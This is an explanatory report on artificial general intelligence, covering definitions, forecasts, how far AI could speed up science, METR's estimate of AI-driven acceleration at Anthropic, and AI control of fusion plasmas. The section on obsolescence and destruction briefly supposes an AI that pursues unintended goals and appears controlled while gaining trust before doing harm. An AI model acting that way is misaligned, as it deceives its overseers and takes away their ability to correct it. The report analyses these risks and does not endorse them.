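# What artificial general intelligence could do for fusion energy, health, scarcity and inequality, and how that weighs against obsolescence and destruction

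## What is AGI, and what is it hoped and feared to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled person. "General" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI. Their leaders, along with many academic researchers, think it could speed up science and engineering enough to make fusion power cheap, cure most diseases and end material scarcity. Many of the same people think it could leave people with no work that anyone would pay them to do, or escape human control and kill everyone. Since September 2026, a few of them have also claimed that AGI already exists.

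### What the terms mean

AGI has no official definition. The best-known one, from the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that this wording leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make up "most". Read literally, it also includes jobs that need a body, such as plumbing and nursing, while a definition based on intellectual tasks does not.

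Their review, written for the research organisation RAND, lists eight competing definitions of AGI. One comes from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities that psychologists measure, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. A system with almost no long-term memory might still do a great deal of paid work, so it could come close to meeting OpenAI's definition while falling well short of Hendrycks's.

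Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AGI could in principle stop at the level of a skilled person, but the gap between AGI and superintelligence may matter less in practice than it seems, because a company that owns one human-level system can run many copies of it at once.

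Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can work through a computer as a remote employee does, direct laboratory equipment and robots, and carry out tasks that take days or weeks on its own. Amodei expected its owner to be able to run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He based his forecast that biology could make decades of progress in a few years on such a system. His bar is higher than the usual one for AGI because he compares the system with the best people in each field and also includes its speed and the number of copies.

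In its surveys, the research group AI Impacts uses "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than workers. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had earlier used the same term for machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and Sarma and colleagues use it in both senses.

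These differences can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues had asked respondents in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and consistent forecasters would have put full automation no later than 2047. Most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording. A news report that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" leaves out the survey's other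 answer.

### The double promise

The hope and the fear are equally old. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

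Good added that the machine had to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote him often omit. He opened the paper by writing that mankind's survival depended on building such a machine soon. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

The companies that later set out to build AGI shared both the hope and the fear. The founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, started it in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In 2011 one of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer that he ranked AI first among the century's risks to humanity. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter whose more than 150 first signatories included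 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders. The signatories called the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable" and asked for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The physicist Max Tegmark, who circulated the letter, was looking for common ground between researchers who feared superintelligence and others, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought the press had dwelt unfairly on the dangers.

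Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. They announced that they wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, but added that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, with no mention of benefits. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who were all running leading AI companies by then, signed it.

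Hopes and fears about AGI both depend largely on the premise that an AI system could out-think people in every domain, so someone who rejects that premise has reason to doubt predictions of miracle cures as well as predictions of extinction. But Sarma and colleagues note that AI could become dangerously skilled at hacking, biology or persuasion before it counts as AGI on any definition. Some benefits could also arrive before AGI. AlphaFold, for example, is useful to biologists even though it is not a general system.

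### What AI systems could do by late 2026

By the end of 2026 AI systems were producing mathematics that no person could fully follow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, developed with the company's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step, and two bodies that support the language and its library of theorems certified it within a day. Alpöge chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. In October, human experts had managed to make sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann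 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Evidence about ordinary professional work comes largely from the AI companies. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By the company's own figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, on a test of multi-step office tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). It is also the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of further AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

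Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends a good deal on the definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The best evidence for their claims is breadth and quick learning. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the testers' standard software around it and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, replies that the public evidence does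 not show human-level competence across the full range of real life, or superiority at most economically valuable work. The Riemann proof may mean that superintelligence is near. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also allows that the skill may not carry far beyond mathematics and code, in which case models could still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness. The doubters have the better case under the wording of OpenAI's own charter, since neither a proof nor a puzzle score measures performance across most of the economy's work.

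### Possible, delivered, received

People who argue about the benefits of AGI often run three claims together: that a benefit is physically possible, that AGI would deliver it, and that people would receive it. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, illustrates the difference. We know it can release energy because it powers the Sun. Whether AGI would produce a power station that runs reliably at a low cost is an engineering question. The answer depends on bottlenecks, the steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process, such as testing materials under years of radiation and pouring concrete. Even a working reactor would not guarantee households cheap electricity, because that also depends on ownership, prices and politics.

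HIV treatment is a well-known case of a medical advance failing to reach patients. Doctors in rich countries began using effective drug combinations in 1996, but most Africans who needed the drugs still had none in the early 2000s. People kept dying for lack of money, clinics and agreement over patents.

The claims combine by multiplication:

P(people benefit) = P(possible) × P(AGI delivers it, if possible) × P(people receive it, if delivered)

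Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these at 95, 60 and 50 percent. No single step looks hopeless, but the product is 28.5 percent. Even this can overstate AGI's contribution. If human engineers would have built the same power station twenty years later without AGI, its contribution is getting the station twenty years sooner, which may be worth a great deal but is less than the whole value of fusion.

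Sarma and colleagues draw a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when it starts to change society measurably. These stages track the spread of an AI system, while the three claims track how its benefits reach people. They note that American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Software spreads fast because a new user needs only an internet connection. Power stations and clinical trials need much more, so the speed of ChatGPT's adoption is a poor guide to how soon AGI would change electricity bills or life expectancy.

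### Obsolescence and destruction

The feared outcomes differ in how bad they are and in whether anyone could reverse them. Obsolescence means that the world no longer needs people for what they used to do. People become economically obsolete when employers can buy the same work from machines for less than a person needs to live on. They become politically obsolete when states stop depending on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which removes much of their power to put pressure on rulers. Obsolescence can also be personal, since people who are comfortable and free may still find that their skill and effort matter to nobody. A person can be obsolete in one of these ways but not the others. For example, someone whose work has been taken over by machines could live on a generous public income and still have a vote that counts.

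Destruction here means existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It could result from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, or from people deliberately using AI to kill or to rule. Political obsolescence becomes destruction when it is universal and irreversible. This could happen without any deaths if governments and companies gradually handed decisions over to AI until people could no longer take any of them back.

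A worldwide dictatorship that a few people use AI to maintain is harder to classify, since some humans would remain in charge. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts such a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe if the world could never recover from it. Mass unemployment, a war that kills millions, or a decade of misrule would be terrible but would not meet the definition, because survivors could rebuild.

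Human extinction would rule out any later benefit, but short of that, good and bad outcomes can arrive together. A country might cure most cancers while most of its people lose their jobs, or enjoy nearly free energy under a government that can now ignore its people. Benefits can also come before harm. An AI system that its makers wrongly believe is under control might supply cures and cheap goods for years before it did any harm, and each success would give people more reason to trust it with more. Often the same ability can be used for both good and harm. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on scientific tests that involve analysing real biological data, and InfoCity reports that its risk rating in biology and chemistry is "high".

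## How much would cheap intelligence speed up science?

The predictions that AGI would make fusion power cheap and cure most diseases rest on the same argument. Research needs skilled thinkers, who are scarce. AGI would make skilled thinking cheap and plentiful, so discoveries that would otherwise take a century might arrive within a decade. But experiments and official approval would still be bottlenecks, and people disagree about the size of the speed-up mostly because they disagree about how much these would slow research.

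### Marginal returns to intelligence

A marginal return is what one more unit of an input adds to output when the other inputs stay the same. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) applied the idea to intelligence and asked how much more a project would achieve if its researchers were cleverer or far more numerous. He expected the answer to vary by task and field. He thought it implausible that superhuman AI would transform the world within days, and equally implausible that it would add very little because data and social factors already limit progress. He named five things that can hold a project back however intelligent its researchers are.

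Even with more intelligence, experiments would take time, because cells divide and animals age at their own rate, and scientists often need one result before they can design the next test. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do much better with the same measurements. Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow so fast that even a vastly better forecaster could predict only slightly further ahead. Laws also restrict experiments on people, officials take time to decide, and habits change slowly. Finally, intelligence can't overcome physical limits such as the speed of light.

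Amodei thought that the laws of physics were the only absolute limit. He thought AI could work around the other obstacles over time, for example by finding a test on cells in a dish to replace a slower one on live animals.

He gave a number for biology, a field he has worked in. He pictured AI as a "virtual biologist" that does everything human biologists do, including designing experiments and directing whoever carries them out. He argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a few broadly useful inventions, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thought powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He based this partly on the history of CRISPR, which scientists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to see they could use to edit genes. The example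 supports his view that valuable ideas go unnoticed because there aren't enough people to think of them, but the factor of ten is still a guess.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tried to estimate the speedup for technology as a whole, starting with the supply of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They measured AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow AI research effort to grow 25-fold a year. At that rate even a small AI workforce would soon catch up, and they thought it likely that AI would match total human research effort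 within two decades.

In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger after that, and growth in AI research effort slows to fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI systems also improve their own software, and the 25-fold growth continues.

Against this growth MacAskill and Moorhouse set the rising difficulty of discovery. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work, an effect known as "fishing out". Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. This second effect goes by the name of "stepping on toes". Economists usually combine the two in an equation of this form:

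rate of progress = c × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and c is a constant. Stepping on toes makes λ less than 1, and fishing out makes β greater than 0. Using a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, the growth is many thousands of times greater than that, and the model yields more than 300 years' worth of progress.

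The model leaves out physical experiments. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse raised the required growth in AI effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Growth in their scenarios still easily exceeded that, and they concluded that a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not if companies kept scaling up AI. The allowance is hard to justify, however, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Adding AI researchers can't shorten a test that has to run for two years.

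They also replied that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. That may be true, but a century's worth of theorems and software would not include the cures and power stations people hope for.

### The speed limit

A short formula shows how much the slow steps matter:

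speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here, s is the share of a project's elapsed time that AI cannot shorten, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about running a program on many processors at once.

A ten-year project that spends half its time on physical experiments would take five and a half years if AI made the other half ten times faster, and slightly more than five if AI made it a hundred times faster. The experiments would still take five years, so the project can't speed up more than twofold. In general, if experiments take up a share s of the original time, the limit is 1/s, so a tenfold speed-up requires s to be at most 10 percent.

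| Share of time AI cannot shorten (s) | Speed-up if the rest is 10x faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100x faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 25% | 3.1x | 3.9x | 4x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 1% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology, which is possible only if AI can shorten tasks that now take up at least nine-tenths of research time.

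MacAskill and Moorhouse replied to this kind of worry, that s would shrink. They argued that with so much cheap thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments. Laboratories could run more experiments in parallel and replace some with simulations, and robots could eventually take over the manual work. Better instruments would also get more information out of each test.

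Suppose the five years of experiments in the ten-year project are ten six-month tests, done one after another. If five of them don't depend on any other result, the team can run them at once, which leaves six rounds of testing, or three years. That raises the limit from 2x to 3.3x. If simulation then replaces three more rounds, eighteen months of testing remain and the limit is 6.7x. To reach tenfold, the team would have to cut the original ten rounds to two. So the reply can work, but only to the extent that tests are independent enough to run in parallel or scientists can trust simulations to replace them.

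AlphaFold is the best real example. Working out the shape of one protein in a laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million shapes. But DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. Where comparable data don't exist, researchers have to do the experiments first. Finding a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a drug, so making that step almost instant shortens the whole process by a much smaller proportion. Nobody appears to have measured s for an entire field of physical science, so a tenfold forecast rests mainly on judgement.

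Other critics think Amodei is too cautious, because he assumes that AI will stay close to the level of the best humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, with an advantage only in speed and numbers, and gives no good reason why it should stop there. Amodei answered in a footnote that AI probably would build better AI, but that things other than intelligence would limit the effect. According to the formula, he is right if greater intelligence only raises k. With s at 10 percent, raising k from a hundred to a million lifts the speed-up from 9.2x to just under 10x. Greater intelligence would matter far more if it also lowered s, perhaps by learning from one experiment what now takes ten. No one knows how far s could fall, since nobody has ever been able to put so much thought into a single problem. The assumption that AI stays near the level of the best humans is reasonable for the first year or two,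 but harder to defend over a decade if AI keeps improving.

### Proofs and open-ended research

AI has sped up mathematics more than any other science. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the work took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Not all of the October results have been thoroughly checked, but Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that many of them are correct.

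Klainerman denies that AI systems have shown an ability to invent new concepts. His example is the general fifth-degree equation. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why, and the theory he created to do so transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman argues that AI companies train their systems to meet objectives that people supply, and asks what objective could have led to calculus or quantum mechanics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. He predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

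The published results do not settle this, because people chose the famous problems and, in the Riemann case, the approach too. But Klainerman's point matters less for fusion and medicine than for pure mathematics. Fusion engineers mostly need better solutions within physics they already understand, so an AI system that could only solve problems people set would still be very useful to them.

Open-ended research is harder to automate than proof because the researcher also has to choose the question, design the tests and judge whether the answer is interesting. In March 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, reported that its AI system had written three machine-learning papers from first idea to final text. One scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop attached to a major conference. Sakana withdrew that paper, as arranged beforehand, and judged that none of the three met the main conference's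 standard. By October 2026, researchers at Anthropic relied heavily on AI, but mostly as an assistant.

### The pace of AI development at Anthropic

That finding comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It sent a small team to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. The team interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

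The estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the real acceleration smaller than it appears.

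METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

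The speed-limit formula shows how both figures could be true. If AI made people's own work 12 times faster but the company only twice as fast, s, the share of time AI leaves untouched, would be about 45 percent. If staff overstated their speedup threefold, so that the true gain was fourfold, s would be about a third. Either share is large, even for software. The estimate is crude because a rise in test scores is not the same as finishing a project sooner. Some of the untouched time may also be work that people have not yet handed over to AI, in which case s could fall quickly.

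METR looked for obstacles that might stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a serious one. It was not confident about this, because its understanding had changed several times during the visit. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, perhaps less than a year away. But a twofold speed-up that comes mostly from AI assisting people is weak evidence that AI could soon do the work without them.

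Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

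Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one of the report's authors during the project, Mother Jones reports. The author declined. Still, METR's visit led to the release of a figure that Anthropic had not published. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

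About two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published research on its own progress. It found only a small increase in speed on a similar measure, using data that Mother Jones describes as richer than what METR could publish. OpenAI's staff still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Anthropic and OpenAI may differ, or the measure may be too noisy to show a change of this size reliably. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that measurement is also getting harder. The evidence makes some speed-up at Anthropic likely, but it does not establish a doubling across the industry.

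### Why physical science is a harder case

Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic would be a poor guide to physics or medicine. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it may not hold for "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Mathematics and software have an unusual number of tasks that a computer can grade. A proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof without a human referee, and a programmer can often test new code within seconds. An AI system can therefore quickly make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying model, and tests each change.

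Chemists and biologists rarely get answers so quickly or cheaply. Experiments use up materials and time on expensive equipment, and when one fails, researchers may not know whether the idea was wrong or someone contaminated the sample. Much of the skill is also missing from the texts AI systems learn from. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported that its AI system Robin had identified a glaucoma drug, ripasudil, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the hypotheses and analysed the data, but people had to carry out the experiments on cells.

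MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Such experiments are hard to avoid in fusion and medicine, because engineers have to build a reactor to learn whether it runs reliably, and new drugs have to be tested in people.

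## Could AGI make fusion a source of cheap power?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will unlock nuclear fusion and provide plentiful, climate-friendly energy, according to The Week. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI to begin an "era of maximum human flourishing", and his company has worked for years on AI for fusion machines. Neither man is neutral, since Altman has backed the fusion company Helion and Google's parent, Alphabet, has invested in a rival, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). AI has already helped control the hot fuel inside experimental machines. But cheap electricity also depends on solving several problems that have little to do with control, and above all on the cost of building a power station.

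### From fusion to electricity

Atomic nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. Most projects use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, because this pair fuses more readily than any other. The two nuclei form a helium nucleus and a neutron, and release about two million times as much energy as burning a molecule of natural gas. The neutron carries four-fifths of that energy into the wall of the machine and heats it, and the heat can drive a turbine as in a conventional power station.

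Fundación Bankinter's *Fusion Energy* (2025) explains that the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, compared with 15 million in the Sun's core. At that temperature it becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into charged particles. No solid container could hold it, so a tokamak, the most studied type of fusion machine, uses magnets to keep the plasma away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. The other main approach uses lasers to crush a fuel pellet so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

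Physicists measure success by Q, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy put into the plasma to heat it. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, has achieved a Q above 1. The laboratory reports that a shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a Q of about 4. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so the facility is far from producing power.

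A tokamak has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose its plasma needs 50 megawatts (MW) of heating, its heating equipment delivers 40 percent of the electricity it draws to the plasma, and its turbines convert 40 percent of the resulting heat back into electricity. The heating equipment then draws 125 MW. At Q = 1 the machine gives off 100 MW of heat, half of it from fusion, and generates 40 MW of electricity, about a third of what the heating equipment draws. At Q = 10 it gives off 550 MW of heat and generates 220 MW of electricity. That leaves 95 MW, some of which has to run the pumps, the cooling and the magnets. On these assumptions, Q has to exceed 5 before the machine generates more electricity than its heating equipment draws.

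In headlines, "net energy" usually refers to the plasma's energy balance, but a plant can sell only the electricity left after powering itself. The difference is large even in a good design. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) expects its planned ARC power station to produce about 1,100 MW of fusion power and send 400 MW to the grid.

### SPARC, ITER and Helion

No tokamak has yet reached a Q of 1. CFS hopes the first will be SPARC, which it is assembling in Devens, Massachusetts. Its magnets use a newer kind of superconducting tape that produces a stronger field, which allows a smaller machine. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's blog, that engineers designed SPARC to reach a Q above 10, which leaves a wide margin for shortfalls. CFS had tested 13 of the main magnets by then and found them nearly identical.

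The start date has been less reliable. In October 2025 CFS expected to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that in July 2026 CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80 percent complete and gave no new date. By October the company was aiming for 2027, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million for fusion energy chips*. After SPARC starts, operators will work up gradually from weak plasmas to Q > 1. CFS says ARC, to be built in Virginia, could supply the grid in the early 2030s.

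ITER, which 35 nations are building in southern France, is much larger and slower. Its designers aim for 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, but it will not generate electricity. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research operations begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039.

Helion has promised the earliest power, but its case is the most doubtful. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other and squeezes them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and generates current without a turbine. In January 2026 Helion's prototype, Polaris, fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees, according to Power Magazine's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. Helion has contracted to supply Microsoft from its first commercial plant, Orion, and used to say that Orion would produce electricity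 by 2028.

*Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has since softened that promise. Its website now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", and an executive ruled out the full 50 MW that year. For Polaris, Helion has replaced the goal of "net electricity" with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy be converted to electricity. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated this year that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. A German colleague, Karl Lackner, found that Helion's fuel ions probably would not stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as its design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and before the ions cool. Measurements from Polaris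 could settle much of this dispute, but Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do.

*Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s. Those firms need investors, so their forecasts are probably optimistic.

### AI control of plasma

Tokamak operators like to stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better, but it also tends to slide up or down into the wall within milliseconds. Engineers normally work out the coil currents in advance and then design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, which must not interfere with one another. They have to redo much of this work for each new plasma shape.

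In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, replaced the whole set of controllers with one neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, a designer wrote a score that rewarded the desired plasma shape, position and current. The network then practised in a physics simulator, where the researchers varied the plasma's properties and added sensor noise and delays to prepare it for the real machine. Finally, they ran it without further training on TCV, a research tokamak at EPFL with a chamber 1.5 metres high, where it set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

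The researchers wanted to keep the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres of its target and the current within 5 kiloamperes. In the basic test, the typical errors were 0.75 centimetres and 0.62 kiloamperes. The same method produced a very tall plasma, one in a shape planned for ITER, and a "snowflake", which spreads escaping particles over more of the wall. It also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues accepted that existing methods could probably have done that, but with much more design work. So the experiment is good evidence that AI can save engineers' time, but weaker evidence that it can do what they can't.

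A plasma held in the right shape can still fail. Its magnetic field forms nested surfaces, like onion layers, and in a "tearing instability" these break and let heat escape. Tearing is the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma collapses. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) write in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma.

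Physics simulations of tearing are too slow to use during an experiment. Seo and colleagues instead built on a model that had learned from measurements to estimate the likelihood of a tear, and they used it to train a controller. The controller's score was:

score = β, if T < k; otherwise k − T

Here β is the plasma's pressure, scaled in a standard way, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, and k is the highest likelihood the researchers would tolerate. Higher pressure produces more fusion, so the controller learned to raise the pressure as far as it could without letting T reach k. It could change the power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape.

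They tested it on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest American tokamak. Under ordinary control at high pressure, a plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and collapsed half a second later. With k at 0.5 or 0.7, the AI controller kept the plasma going until the planned end of the run. With k at 0.2 it failed, because its training had left out a minimum beam power that the operators had set. The model predicted the tear 300 milliseconds before the collapse and the controller tried to cut the beam power, but the power was already at that minimum. Seo and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. Three runs are too few to show how often such a controller would fail over years of operation.

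Since then researchers have tried similar methods on more machines. In 2025 a team that included MIT, EPFL and CFS tested a learned model of how to shut a plasma down safely (Wang, Pau and colleagues, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, 2025). *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes an experiment on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak. The references in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) include other work from that year on DIII-D and the Chinese machines EAST and EXL-50U, though at least one of those studies used only a simulator.

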